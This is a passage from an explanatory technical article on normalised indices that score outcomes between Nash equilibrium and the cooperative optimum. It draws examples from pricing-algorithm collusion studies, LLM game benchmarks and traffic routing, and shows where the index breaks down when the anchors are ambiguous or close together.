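# Scoring outcomes between Nash equilibrium and cooperation: where the indices break down

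## What the index measures and who uses it

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Players who each pursue their own interest often end up with less than they could have had together. Researchers who study such players, whether students in a laboratory, pricing programs or AI agents, want to know how much of that shortfall a group avoided. A common measure is a score that assigns 0 to the outcome of self-interested play, 1 to the best outcome the group could reach, and proportional values to all other outcomes. Computing the score takes two subtractions and one division, and most of its problems come from the division.

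### Payoffs, equilibrium and optimum

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much a result is worth to a player, such as profit, money or points in an experiment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual small example, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator receives nothing. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give their language-model agents exactly this game in *CoopEval*.

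Defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 against 2 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects). So two players who each care only about their own payoff will both defect. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but many games have several, and in some games equilibrium requires the players to randomise over their actions.

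Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation. The usual way to measure the difference for the group is total welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that models AI safety risks as small games, uses this sum and calls the outcome with the largest total the "socially optimal outcome". In the prisoner's dilemma above, that outcome is mutual cooperation, with a total of 4, compared with 2 at the equilibrium.

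### The formula

Write W for the welfare the players achieved, N for welfare at the equilibrium (the Nash anchor) and O for welfare at the optimum (the cooperative anchor). The interpolation index is

I = (W − N) / (O − N).

The denominator, O − N, is the gap (g), the most that cooperation could add. Here N = 2 and O = 4, so g = 2.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total W | Index I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (2, 2) | 4 | (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 |
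| One defects | (3, 0) or (0, 3) | 3 | (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Both defect | (1, 1) | 2 | (2 − 2) / 2 = 0 |

The formula may look like one choice among many, but two modest requirements force it. Suppose the score is a straight-line function of welfare, aW + b, so that an extra point of welfare always adds the same amount to the score. Suppose also that the equilibrium scores 0 and the optimum scores 1:

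aN + b = 0 and aO + b = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a(O − N) = 1, so a = 1 / (O − N) and b = −N / (O − N). Substituting these into aW + b gives the interpolation index, so the only choices left for a linear scale are what to measure and which two anchors to use. A curved scale can also run from 0 to 1 (the square of I does, and changes the middle row of the table to 0.25), but then a point of welfare counts for more near one end than near the other. If O equals N, the index is undefined, because the subtraction gives a × 0 = 1, which no value of a satisfies.

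A score of 0.5 means that the players captured half of the extra total payoff that the optimum offers over the equilibrium. Outcomes with different play and different splits of the payoff can all score 0.5. In the table, that score belongs to a lone defection, where one player took everything. Two players who both cooperate in half their rounds and both defect in the other half also average a total of 3, so they score 0.5 while sharing equally. Two players who each toss a coin also score 0.5 on average. Measured by the payoff of the worse-off player, another welfare function that *GT-HarmBench* considers, the lone defection drops from 0.5 to −1, because the worse-off player gets 1 at the equilibrium and 0 in the lone defection.

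In this table, the index happens to equal the share of cooperative acts, because each one adds exactly one point to the total. If the lone defector's payoff drops from 3 to 2.5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but one cooperator out of two now gives an index of only (2.5 − 2) / 2 = 0.25. The index also does not reflect the size of the stakes. Closing half of a two-cent gap scores 0.5, and so does closing half of a two-million-dollar gap.

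### The link to the price of anarchy

Computer scientists and economists also use the price of anarchy, another well-known measure of the welfare lost to self-interest. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for payoffs in the usual way, as welfare at the optimum divided by welfare at the worst equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 4 / 2 = 2.

If the Nash anchor is that same worst equilibrium and N is positive, the two measures are close relatives. Divide the top and the bottom of the index by N:

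I = (W/N − 1) / (O/N − 1) = (W/N − 1) / (PoA − 1).

For the lone defection, W/N is 1.5, and (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1) is 0.5 as before. The price of anarchy depends only on the game, so W/N is the only term that reflects what the players did. The index is the players' percentage gain over equilibrium divided by the largest percentage gain available. If the price of anarchy is 1.01, cooperation can add at most one per cent, and that one per cent moves the index all the way from 0 to 1.

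When the price of anarchy (PoA) is exactly 1, the equilibrium is already optimal. O − N and PoA − 1 are then both zero, so both versions of the formula fail, although the price of anarchy itself is still well defined. A weakness of the price of anarchy is that adding a constant to everyone's payoffs changes it but not the index.

### From laboratory markets to pricing algorithms

Economists used the formula before computer scientists did, mainly to study oligopolies, which are markets with a few sellers. Each seller gains by undercutting the others, but together they would earn most by charging what a monopolist would charge, so high prices count as cooperation and price cuts as defection. The index measures only the firms' welfare, so a score of 1 is the best outcome for them and a bad one for their customers.

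Vernon Smith used an early version of the index in his 1981 laboratory experiments, in which a single seller faced several buyers. EconPort's *Experiments on Monopoly Behavior under the Double Auction Institution* defines his index of monopoly effectiveness as actual profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit. The index was about 0.6 in the final periods when buyers and seller could both make offers, and 1 when the seller posted a price. It was zero at the competitive profit rather than at a Nash equilibrium among rival sellers, because there was only one seller.

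Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, reanalysed four sets of experiments to find out whether sellers collude more when they set prices (Bertrand competition) or quantities (Cournot competition). They scored each market by (x − x at Nash) / (x at joint profit maximum − x at Nash), which puts the Nash equilibrium at zero. They computed this "degree of collusion" twice, with x as the average price and then as the average profit. Price-setters were more collusive on both measures, but the size of the scores differed considerably. In one set of two-seller markets where subjects could work out each other's profits, price-setters averaged 0.52 on price and 0.44 on profit, while quantity-setters averaged −0.24 on price and −1.37 on profit. Engel (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis of Oligopoly Experiments*, later used the same normalisation to compare results from some 500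 experimental settings, and Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, applied it to sellers' choices.

The version that now dominates work on algorithms comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They let Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method: the program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest value, sometimes picks at random, and updates the table with the profit that follows. In the baseline there were two firms, fifteen possible prices and a memory of one period, and each session ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The outcome measure was

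Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit),

with the Nash profit taken from a single round of the pricing game. That has become the standard baseline, as Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, note, although a game repeated many times can have other equilibria with higher prices.

Calvano and colleagues called Δ the "average profit gain". It ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across their grid of learning and exploration settings, and its mean was 84.9 per cent in the experiment they examined most closely. Small values need some care because the fifteen available prices did not include the exact Nash price. Two programs that simply rounded the Nash price up to the next available price would already show a gain of about 12 per cent.

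*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) uses "collusion index" for the score on the firms' combined profits and "profit gain" for a single firm's score. With two symmetric firms, the index is the average of their profit gains, which can hide a large difference between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, when one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector's profit gain is (3 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 2 and the cooperator's is (0 − 1) / (2 − 1) = −1, which average to 0.5.

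Two replications report mean collusion indices that look almost identical. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs for two million steps each, switched the learning off, and measured a mean of 0.668 with a standard deviation of 0.184. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, ran the same kind of market 500 times, for a million periods each, with the same weight on future profits, and found a mean of 0.65.

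The near-agreement between 0.668 and 0.65 is mostly an accident, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compute the index from prices and Eschenbaum and Meylahn compute it from profits. In this market the Nash price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925. Joint profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens towards its peak at the monopoly price. Two firms that both charge the price halfway between these therefore score 0.5 on price but, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn report, 0.70 on profit. By the same demand formula, two firms sharing a price 0.668 of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price would score about 0.86 on profit, close to the 2020 figure. A profit score of 0.65 needs a shared price only about 0.45 of the way up. Averages over many unequal pairs don't convert as neatly, but the conversion is good enough to show that the 0.65 describes markedly less collusion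 than the 0.668. Training time may partly explain the difference. After a million periods on Eschenbaum and Meylahn's exploration schedule, each program still chose at random about 2 per cent of the time, whereas the 2020 sessions ran until behaviour had settled.

Profit gains from algorithmic pricing vary and are not always around two thirds. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports gains between 10 and 60 per cent over 100 runs, with a mean of about 30 per cent. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 and kept the training budget fixed, their mean fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

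The index also does not measure what keeps prices high. Calvano and colleagues insisted that collusion in the economist's sense requires a scheme of rewards and punishments, and that high prices alone do not prove one exists. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested for such a scheme and found none, since on average a program could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5 per cent with the best possible deviation against its partner. When they paired programs from separate training runs, the index dropped from 0.669 to 0.134. The first score was accurate for the original pairs, but no one could have predicted from it that the high prices would disappear with a change of partner.

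### Language-model agents

Researchers have since applied the formula to agents built on large language models, sometimes keeping the same market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) and *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) both use the price version, with the same monopoly anchor of 1.925.

Other work applies the same score outside markets. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had thirteen language models play one-shot games against copies of themselves. The copies could not communicate and had no information about each other except that both were running the same model. The paper scores results at or above equilibrium with the interpolation index, using the worst symmetric equilibrium as N and the outcome with the highest joint payoff as O. Below equilibrium it uses a different denominator. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the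 seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna did as well in some types, but scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, in public goods games and in the battle of the sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a score in that range doesn't answer the question from the table above, because it can come from two copies that settle on a mixture of cooperating and defecting or from a pair in which one copy exploits the other.

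*GT-HarmBench* gives no partial credit. It reports the share of outcomes that reach the maximum total, so a lone defection in the prisoner's dilemma counts as a miss, whereas the interpolation index gives it half credit. Partial credit is the index's appeal, but it is useful only if the distance between the anchors is meaningful.

How much a score means depends on four questions. Which equilibrium and which optimum should anchor it? What happens to the score when the two are close or equal? What does a value below 0 or above 1 mean, such as the quantity-setters' −1.37? Can researchers rescale the payoffs, or average scores from different games, without changing the conclusion?

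## Choosing the equilibrium and the optimum

A game's rules determine its payoffs but not which outcome should score 0 and which should score 1. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and people can reasonably disagree about which outcome is best for a group. Researchers therefore have to choose both outcomes, and nearly every score depends on their choice.

Rearranging the formula shows what a different Nash anchor does. The distance between a score and a perfect 1 is

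1 − I = (O − W) / (O − N).

N appears only in the denominator of the shortfall, so replacing it with another value N′ below O multiplies every shortfall in that game by (O − N) / (O − N′). Groups in the same game keep their ranking, but their scores change, and a positive score can turn negative.

### Several equilibria in one game

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which takes two people to catch, or a hare, which takes one. Suppose they get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

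Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hares is another, since a hunter who switches drops from 2 to 0. In the third equilibrium, each hunter goes for the stag with probability 2/3, which makes both actions yield 8/3 on average. The total payoffs in the three equilibria are 8, 4 and 5.33, compared with an optimum of 8.

A pair that hunts the stag together in half its rounds and hares together in the other half gets an average total of 6, while a pair that splits up gets a total of 3.

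| Nash anchor | N | Gap | Score for a total of 6 | Score for a total of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hares | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Both randomise | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0.25 | −0.88 |
| Both hunt the stag | 8 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Anchoring on the worst equilibrium gives players credit for finding a better one. That seems right for a stag hunt, where the difficulty is trusting the other hunter enough to ignore the hares. Anchoring on the best equilibrium gives credit only for outcomes better than every equilibrium, and the stag hunt has none. The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium, and Sinishaw and colleagues use the worst symmetric one, so both leave a positive gap between equilibrium and optimum in this game. However, equal scores then mean different things in different games. Closing the gap in a prisoner's dilemma requires players to pass up a profitable defection,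 while closing it in a stag hunt requires no sacrifice from a player who expects the other to hunt the stag.

The worst equilibrium can also be one that few people would expect to see. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory market with two sellers, no production costs and 60 computerised buyers who would each pay up to 4. The sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The cheaper seller served every buyer, and sellers with equal prices split them. In a single round, a shared price of 0, 1 or 2 is an equilibrium. At a shared price of 2, each seller serves 30 buyers and earns 60, and a seller who undercuts to 1 serves all 60 buyers but still earns only 60. At a shared price of 3, undercutting to 2 raises a seller's profit from 90 to 120.

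Joint profit is highest at a price of 4, so that is the cooperative anchor. The scores below follow from the profits.

| Price both charge | Profit each | Score with anchor at price 0 | Anchor at price 1 | Anchor at price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 120 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the index is anchored at price 0, a market in exact one-shot equilibrium can score 0.5. Price 0 is also an odd equilibrium, because a seller who charges it is certain to earn nothing and could never do worse by charging 1. Normann and colleagues sensibly treat all three prices as competitive, but an index with a single zero point cannot do the same.

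### Equilibria that a price grid creates

Two of those three equilibria exist only because prices had to be whole numbers. With smaller price steps, a seller facing a rival at 2 could take the whole market by charging 1.99, and the undercutting would continue down to 0.

The simulated markets in the pricing literature have a milder form of the same problem. Their products differ, so a price cut attracts only some of the rival's customers, and a continuous range of prices gives exactly one equilibrium. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* derives it from the condition that a small price change no longer raises a firm's profit:

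price = cost + 0.25 / (1 − s),

where s is the firm's share of potential customers. With a cost of 1, the share comes to about 0.47 and the price to about 1.473. Learning programs, however, usually pick from a short list of prices, and 1.473 is often not on it.

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, had two Q-learning programs choose among 20 prices and varied how often both updated at the same time. They also computed the equilibria of the 20-price game. The most collusive equilibrium had an index of 0.043, so they treat any lower index as non-collusive.

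Their figure is easy to reproduce with 20 prices spaced evenly over a range that extends past the Nash and monopoly prices by a tenth of the distance between them. The Nash price then falls between two neighbouring prices on the list, 1.456 and 1.485. Both firms charging 1.456 is an equilibrium, and so is both charging 1.485, because a firm that moves alone to any other price on the list loses a little profit. With the continuous Nash profit as zero, the lower-price equilibrium scores −0.06 and the higher-price one scores 0.043.

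A shorter list of prices raises the threshold. With 15 prices, the more usual number, the first price above Nash is about 1.505. Both firms charging it is again an equilibrium, though only just, and it scores 0.12. So the 12 per cent that rounding up yields in the market of Calvano and colleagues is what self-interested firms can earn in a single round of the game the programs actually played, not just a rounding error. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) also uses 15 prices and puts zero at the one-shot Nash profit, and on such a list an index of 0.1 is no evidence of collusion.

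A grid can raise equilibrium prices only by a limited amount. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, remove every price that earns less than some other price whatever the rival charges, then repeat this with the remaining prices. No equilibrium can use a removed price. They prove that all surviving prices lie within two grid steps of the continuous Nash price. On the 15-price list, this bound allows a shared price of 1.544, which scores 0.25, while the true maximum is 0.12. Doubling the number of prices roughly halves the range. Nisan and Zerah also show that a broad class of learning algorithms, those that learn to drop actions that have almost always done worse than some alternative, end up charging prices in this range nearly all the time. Two such algorithms can therefore produce a small positive index without colluding.

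A researcher can either move the zero point to one of the grid's own equilibria or report the grid's highest equilibrium score next to the results. The second option keeps scores comparable between studies with different price grids. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) marks the highest equilibrium score with a dashed line on the colour scale of its results.

### One round or many

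After each round in the laboratory market, there was a 95 per cent chance of another, which adds equilibria. If both sellers charge 4, each earns 120 per round. A seller who undercuts to 3 earns 180 once, and nothing afterwards if the rival responds by charging 0 for ever. If δ is the chance of another round, staying at 4 earns an expected total of 120 / (1 − δ), which is at least 180 when δ is at least 1/3. The actual chance, 0.95, is well above that, so the monopoly price of 4 is an equilibrium of the repeated game, as is a price of 3.

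Using the best repeated-game equilibrium as the baseline would therefore make N equal to O, leaving no range in which to score outcomes. The pricing studies avoid this by using a single-round baseline, but players can then score high while still being in equilibrium in the repeated game they are playing.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn count every equilibrium in a version of the standard two-firm pricing game with only three prices (Nash, monopoly and the midpoint), where each firm can react to the previous round. As the weight on future profit varies, they find 101 different equilibria, of which 28 score 0, 48 score 0.70 and 25 score 1. More than 70 per cent of the equilibria therefore score well above the "Nash" score of 0. These counts of possible strategies do not show how often learning programs reach each one.

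Even the equilibria that score 0 are not all competitive. In 27 of the 28, the firms would hold a high price forever if they started there, and would drop permanently to the Nash price after any deviation. They score 0 because Eschenbaum and Meylahn score the outcome that most starting points lead to. The same strategies would score 0.70 or 1 if play began at their high price.

Using the one-shot Nash payoff as the index's zero is also open to question if the firms' real decision is which algorithm to use. In the model that Conjeaud studies, two players each choose how often their Q-learning program tries a random action, and the programs then play on their behalf indefinitely. The programs have no memory of past prices. Conjeaud proves that in every pure equilibrium of the game in which players choose these rates, both earn strictly more than the one-shot Nash payoff. Self-interested firms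 that choose their software well would therefore always score above 0. Whether this is collusion or a better baseline for self-interest is partly a matter of definition, but the index is built to count it as collusion.

Fixing the number of rounds removes the repeated-game problem but can introduce another. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) models two airlines that each sell a fixed stock of seats over 20 periods. In the last period no one can punish a price cut, so both firms compete. Because they will compete then whatever happens, neither can threaten to punish a price cut in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. The only equilibrium is to compete throughout, so in this game a positive score indicates play away from equilibrium. Programs trained with two common deep-learning methods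 still averaged scores of 0.43 and 0.23.

Limited stock, however, raises the Nash price from 1.473 to 1.693, because a firm that is about to run out of seats gains little by undercutting. The monopoly price stays at 1.925. Two airlines that both charge 1.693 score 0 on a price index that uses the correct Nash price. An analyst who overlooked the seat limits and used 1.473 would give them 0.49.

### Several candidates for the optimum

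The upper anchor is also hard to choose when players want to cooperate but prefer different ways of doing it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

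Bach has the higher total (5 against 4), but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player (2 against 1). If welfare is the product of the two payoffs, the best plan is for both players to go to the same concert, chosen by a fair coin toss. This gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert on its own. All three welfare functions (the total, the minimum and the product) have serious defenders.

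Stastny and colleagues avoid choosing. They take a set of welfare functions, compute an index for each one, and keep the highest:

score = max over w of [w(outcome) − w(disagreement)] / [best w − w(disagreement)].

The zero point is the disagreement outcome, where both players receive zero in this game. The paper's experiments on this game combined total welfare with a function that penalises inequality. The table replaces that function with the worse-off player's payoff, which is simpler to compute.

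| Outcome | Average payoffs | Index on total | Index on worse-off player | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | (4, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | (2, 2) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| One shared coin | (3, 1.5) | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Each tosses a separate coin | (1.5, 0.75) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Different concerts | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the maximum penalizes a pair for failing to agree, but not for which concert it chooses or how that choice divides the benefit. This suited the experiments, which tested whether agents that had trained separately could still cooperate. In the concert game, agents trained on the same welfare function did slightly worse when paired with an unfamiliar partner, and agents trained on different functions did much worse. If total welfare had been the only standard, a pair that agreed on Stravinsky would have lost a fifth of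 its score even though it had cooperated.

Because the scoring is this forgiving, an outcome can score 1 even when one player takes four fifths of the total. The shared coin, arguably the fairest way to give both players a chance at the concert they prefer, scores lower than either concert alone. Adding a welfare function to the set can raise scores but never lower them, so a long enough list would give a 1 to almost any outcome that wastes nothing. Stastny and colleagues limit this by considering only impartial functions, those that ignore which player gets which payoff. In another of their examples, the two agreements have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). A function that counted only the second player's payoff would give the second agreement a 1, but no impartial function prefers it. With disagreement at zero, it scores 12/25, or 0.48, on the total and 0.1 on the worse-off player's payoff.

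In the concert game, the same outcome can get very different scores depending on the anchors. Suppose both players choose Stravinsky. They score 1 if we take the maximum over both welfare functions, and 0.8 if we use total welfare alone. The game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise, with an average total of 2. If that equilibrium replaces disagreement as the zero point, the score on total welfare is (4 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0.67. Both choosing Stravinsky is also an equilibrium, and using it as the zero point gives a score of 0.

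### Price or profit

When all firms charge the same price, a simple formula often links the price and profit versions of the index.

Suppose joint profit is a quadratic function of the shared price p, with its peak at the monopoly price M:

profit = A − k(M − p)².

Here A is the monopoly profit and k is a positive constant. Linear demand with a constant unit cost gives exactly this shape. If n is the Nash price, the gap in profit is k(M − n)², and the gain over Nash is k(M − n)² − k(M − p)². Dividing the gain by the gap cancels k:

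I_profit = 1 − [(M − p) / (M − n)]².

The fraction in brackets is the shortfall of the price index, 1 − I_price. Therefore

I_profit = 1 − (1 − I_price)².

A price halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices scores 0.5 on the price index and 0.75 on the profit index. A price index of 1.5 also gives a profit index of 0.75, because exceeding the monopoly price by half the gap reduces profit as much as falling short of it by half the gap. The profit index therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even though customers pay a higher price in the second.

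The same formula holds for quantities. In one of the markets in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 200 minus total output. Two firms with no costs each produce 66.7 at the Nash equilibrium, for a total profit of 8,889, and 50 at joint monopoly, for a total profit of 10,000. If each produces 58.3, halfway between the two, total profit is 9,722 and the index is 833 / 1,111, or 0.75.

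Near the Nash end, the profit index rises about twice as fast as the price index. Near the monopoly end it barely changes, and a price index of 0.9 corresponds to a profit index of 0.99. Profit scores therefore make weak collusion look stronger and make strong collusion harder to tell apart from near-perfect collusion. The simulated markets are not exactly quadratic, but at a price index of 0.5 their profit index is 0.70, close to the formula's 0.75.

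The formula applies to one shared price, not to averages. If the price index has mean m and variance v across several markets, the mean profit index is 1 − (1 − m)² − v. Two markets with prices halfway between Nash and monopoly average 0.5 on price and 0.75 on profit. One market at Nash and one at monopoly also average 0.5 on price, but only 0.5 on profit. A study that reports only one of the two measures should therefore also report how much the price index varies across markets.

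Firms within one market can also differ, and the analyst has to choose how to combine their scores. Adding or averaging the scores also assumes that the firms' payoffs are in comparable units. Friedrich and colleagues point out that profit gains of (0.1, 0.1), (0, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.3) all average 0.1, although in the last case one firm is exploiting the other. They instead take the square root of the size of each firm's gain, keep the gain's sign, average the roots and square the result. Under that rule the three cases score 0.1, 0.05 and about 0.013. The anchors stay at 0 and 1, but almost all the scores between them change. They describe the choice as subjective and say its trade-offs depend on which outcomes an analyst most wants to tell apart.

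### Anchors taken from tested agents

All the anchors so far were calculated. Calculation may not be practical in large simulated worlds, where agents see only part of their surroundings and act for thousands of steps, and researchers have used the scores of actual agents instead.

The best-known case is *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of more than 50 such worlds and over 250 test scenarios in which trained agents meet unfamiliar partners. It rescales the trained agents' average reward so that the worst agent tested scores 0 and the best scores 1. Two agents were meant to supply these limits. One chose its actions at random. The other, called an exploiter, trained for a billion steps on the test scenario itself to maximise its own reward. Neither corresponds to a Nash equilibrium or a cooperative optimum, because random play is usually worse than self-interested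 play and an exploiter may earn its reward at its partners' expense.

The exploiter often failed to set a meaningful upper limit. Agapiou and colleagues list the scenarios in which it did no better than the random agent:

- *Clean Up*, scenario 1
- *Collaborative Cooking*, scenario 2 in the Asymmetric, Circuit, Cramped and Figure Eight versions
- *Commons Harvest: Closed*, scenario 3
- *Paintball: King of the Hill*, scenarios 0, 1 and 3
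- *Predator Prey: Random Forest*, scenario 3
- *Running with Scissors in the Matrix: Repeated*, scenarios 0 to 4, until a second exploiter with a different design replaced the first and did well
- *Territory: Inside Out*, scenario 1

When the exploiter fails, the top anchor becomes the score of the best ordinary agent. That agent then scores 1 even if it played badly, and the others look better than they should. The random agent also caused a problem in scenario 0 of *Collaborative Cooking*, where it beat every other agent because it stayed out of the way of competent partners while the trained agents interfered with them.

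In *Coins*, the lower anchor was too low. Agents that defect against each other in this world usually earn around zero, and agents that cooperate earn large positive rewards, but the random agent, which set the anchor, earned a large negative reward. If, for illustration, the random agent got −100, the best agent got 10 and a defecting agent got 0, the defector would score 100 / 110, or 0.91. With the zero point at mutual defection, it would score 0. By the shortfall formula at the start of this section, lowering the bottom anchor shrinks every agent's distance from 1. All the trained agents got high scores in *Coins*, but Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

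Scores of this kind also depend on which other agents were tested. A new agent that beats the old maximum lowers the scores of almost all the others, even though their play has not changed. Estimated anchors also have sampling noise, which affects scores most when the gap between the anchors is small.

Several later suites use game-theoretic anchors again, mostly by returning to small games with known payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues colour their payoff tables relative to the Nash equilibrium and the cooperative outcome of the underlying game, and Sinishaw and colleagues compute the equilibria directly from the payoff tables. Friedrich and colleagues show that the anchors can sometimes be calculated for larger games too. Their airline market has no formula for either anchor, so they solve for both numerically, and both values stay the same whichever agent is tested.

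Game-theoretic anchors can still be ambiguous. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tests 41 language models in six games and compares their behaviour with a Nash equilibrium and a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which no player can gain without another losing. The paper treats the Pareto optimum as the socially efficient outcome, but a game can have many Pareto optima. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, but so is a lone defection, because any other outcome would leave the defector with less than 3. Three of the game's four outcomes, all except mutual defection, could therefore serve as the upper anchor.

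## When equilibrium and optimum nearly coincide

Even with well-chosen anchors, the index can fail because it divides by the distance between them. That distance is zero in some games and tiny in many ordinary ones. Players in these games lose little or nothing by acting in their own interest.

### Games with no gap

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. In matching pennies, the usual example, two players each show a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the faces match and loses a penny if they differ. The payoffs always add up to zero, so W, N and O are all zero and the index is 0/0 however the players behave. Sinishaw and colleagues exclude their constant-sum controls from scoring for this reason.

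The gap is also zero when the equilibrium at the Nash anchor already has the highest total, as can happen in road traffic. When drivers each choose their own fastest route, they can all end up slower than if a planner had assigned the routes. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) measured this inefficiency in a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls. They computed the price of anarchy, which for costs is the total at equilibrium (here, travel time) divided by the lowest possible total. It is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, so drivers' own choices already minimize total travel time, and roughly 1.005 at the median load of about 360,000 trips an hour.

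Sioux Falls is fairly typical. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy approaches 1 in very light and very heavy traffic on any network whose delays are polynomial functions of the traffic. They also construct a three-road network with stranger delay functions where it never does. At the median load in Sioux Falls, a planner could save drivers about half a per cent of their travel time. If a faulty traffic report makes total travel time one per cent longer than at equilibrium, the drivers score about −2.

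When O equals N, no outcome can have a total above N, so W either equals both anchors or falls below them. If W equals them, the formula gives 0/0. If W is lower, the formula divides a nonzero loss by zero. An analyst should distinguish these cases, because the players reached the highest possible total in the first and fell short of it in the second.

Statisticians have the same problem with R², which scores predictions at 1 if they are perfect and at 0 if they do no better than always predicting the average. If every data point has the same value, predicting the average is perfect, so it should score both 0 and 1. By default, the *r2_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives perfect predictions of such data a 1 and imperfect ones a 0. If that setting is turned off, it returns "not a number" for perfect predictions and minus infinity for imperfect ones.

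### Why no repair is continuous

A short proof shows that no formula can agree with the index at both anchors and also pass smoothly through a gap of zero.

Let S(W, N, O) be any score that depends on the three welfare values. It need not be a straight line. Suppose that equilibrium always scores 0 and the optimum always scores 1 when O is above N:

S(N, N, O) = 0 and S(O, N, O) = 1.

As O falls towards 2 with N fixed at 2, the three inputs in both expressions approach (2, 2, 2). If S were continuous there, S(2, 2, 2) would have to equal 0 by the left-hand equation and 1 by the right-hand equation, so S cannot be continuous at that point.

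The limit could also be any other number. If players always capture a fraction c of the gap g, then W = N + cg and their score is c, however small g becomes. Setting the score to 0.3 when the gap is zero is therefore as justified as setting it to 0 or 1.

An analyst could avoid the problem by scoring actions instead of welfare, giving 1 to two players who choose the action labelled "cooperate" and 0 to two who choose "defect", even when both pairs receive identical payoffs. That score is continuous, but it no longer measures what cooperation achieved. An index that still uses welfare must give up the score of 0 at equilibrium, the score of 1 at the optimum, continuity, or coverage of games where the gap between equilibrium and optimum is small.

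### A prisoner's dilemma with a shrinking reward

Suppose two players get 1 each if both defect and 1 + e each if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets 0. For any e between 0 and 0.5 this is a prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium total is 2, the optimum is 2 + 2e and a lone defection gives 1.5, so the lone defection scores

(1.5 − 2) / 2e = −0.25 / e.

| e | Gap | Score of a lone defection | Score of 99 rounds of mutual cooperation and one lone defection |
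|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.625 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −2.5 | 0.965 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −25 | 0.74 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | −250 | −1.51 |

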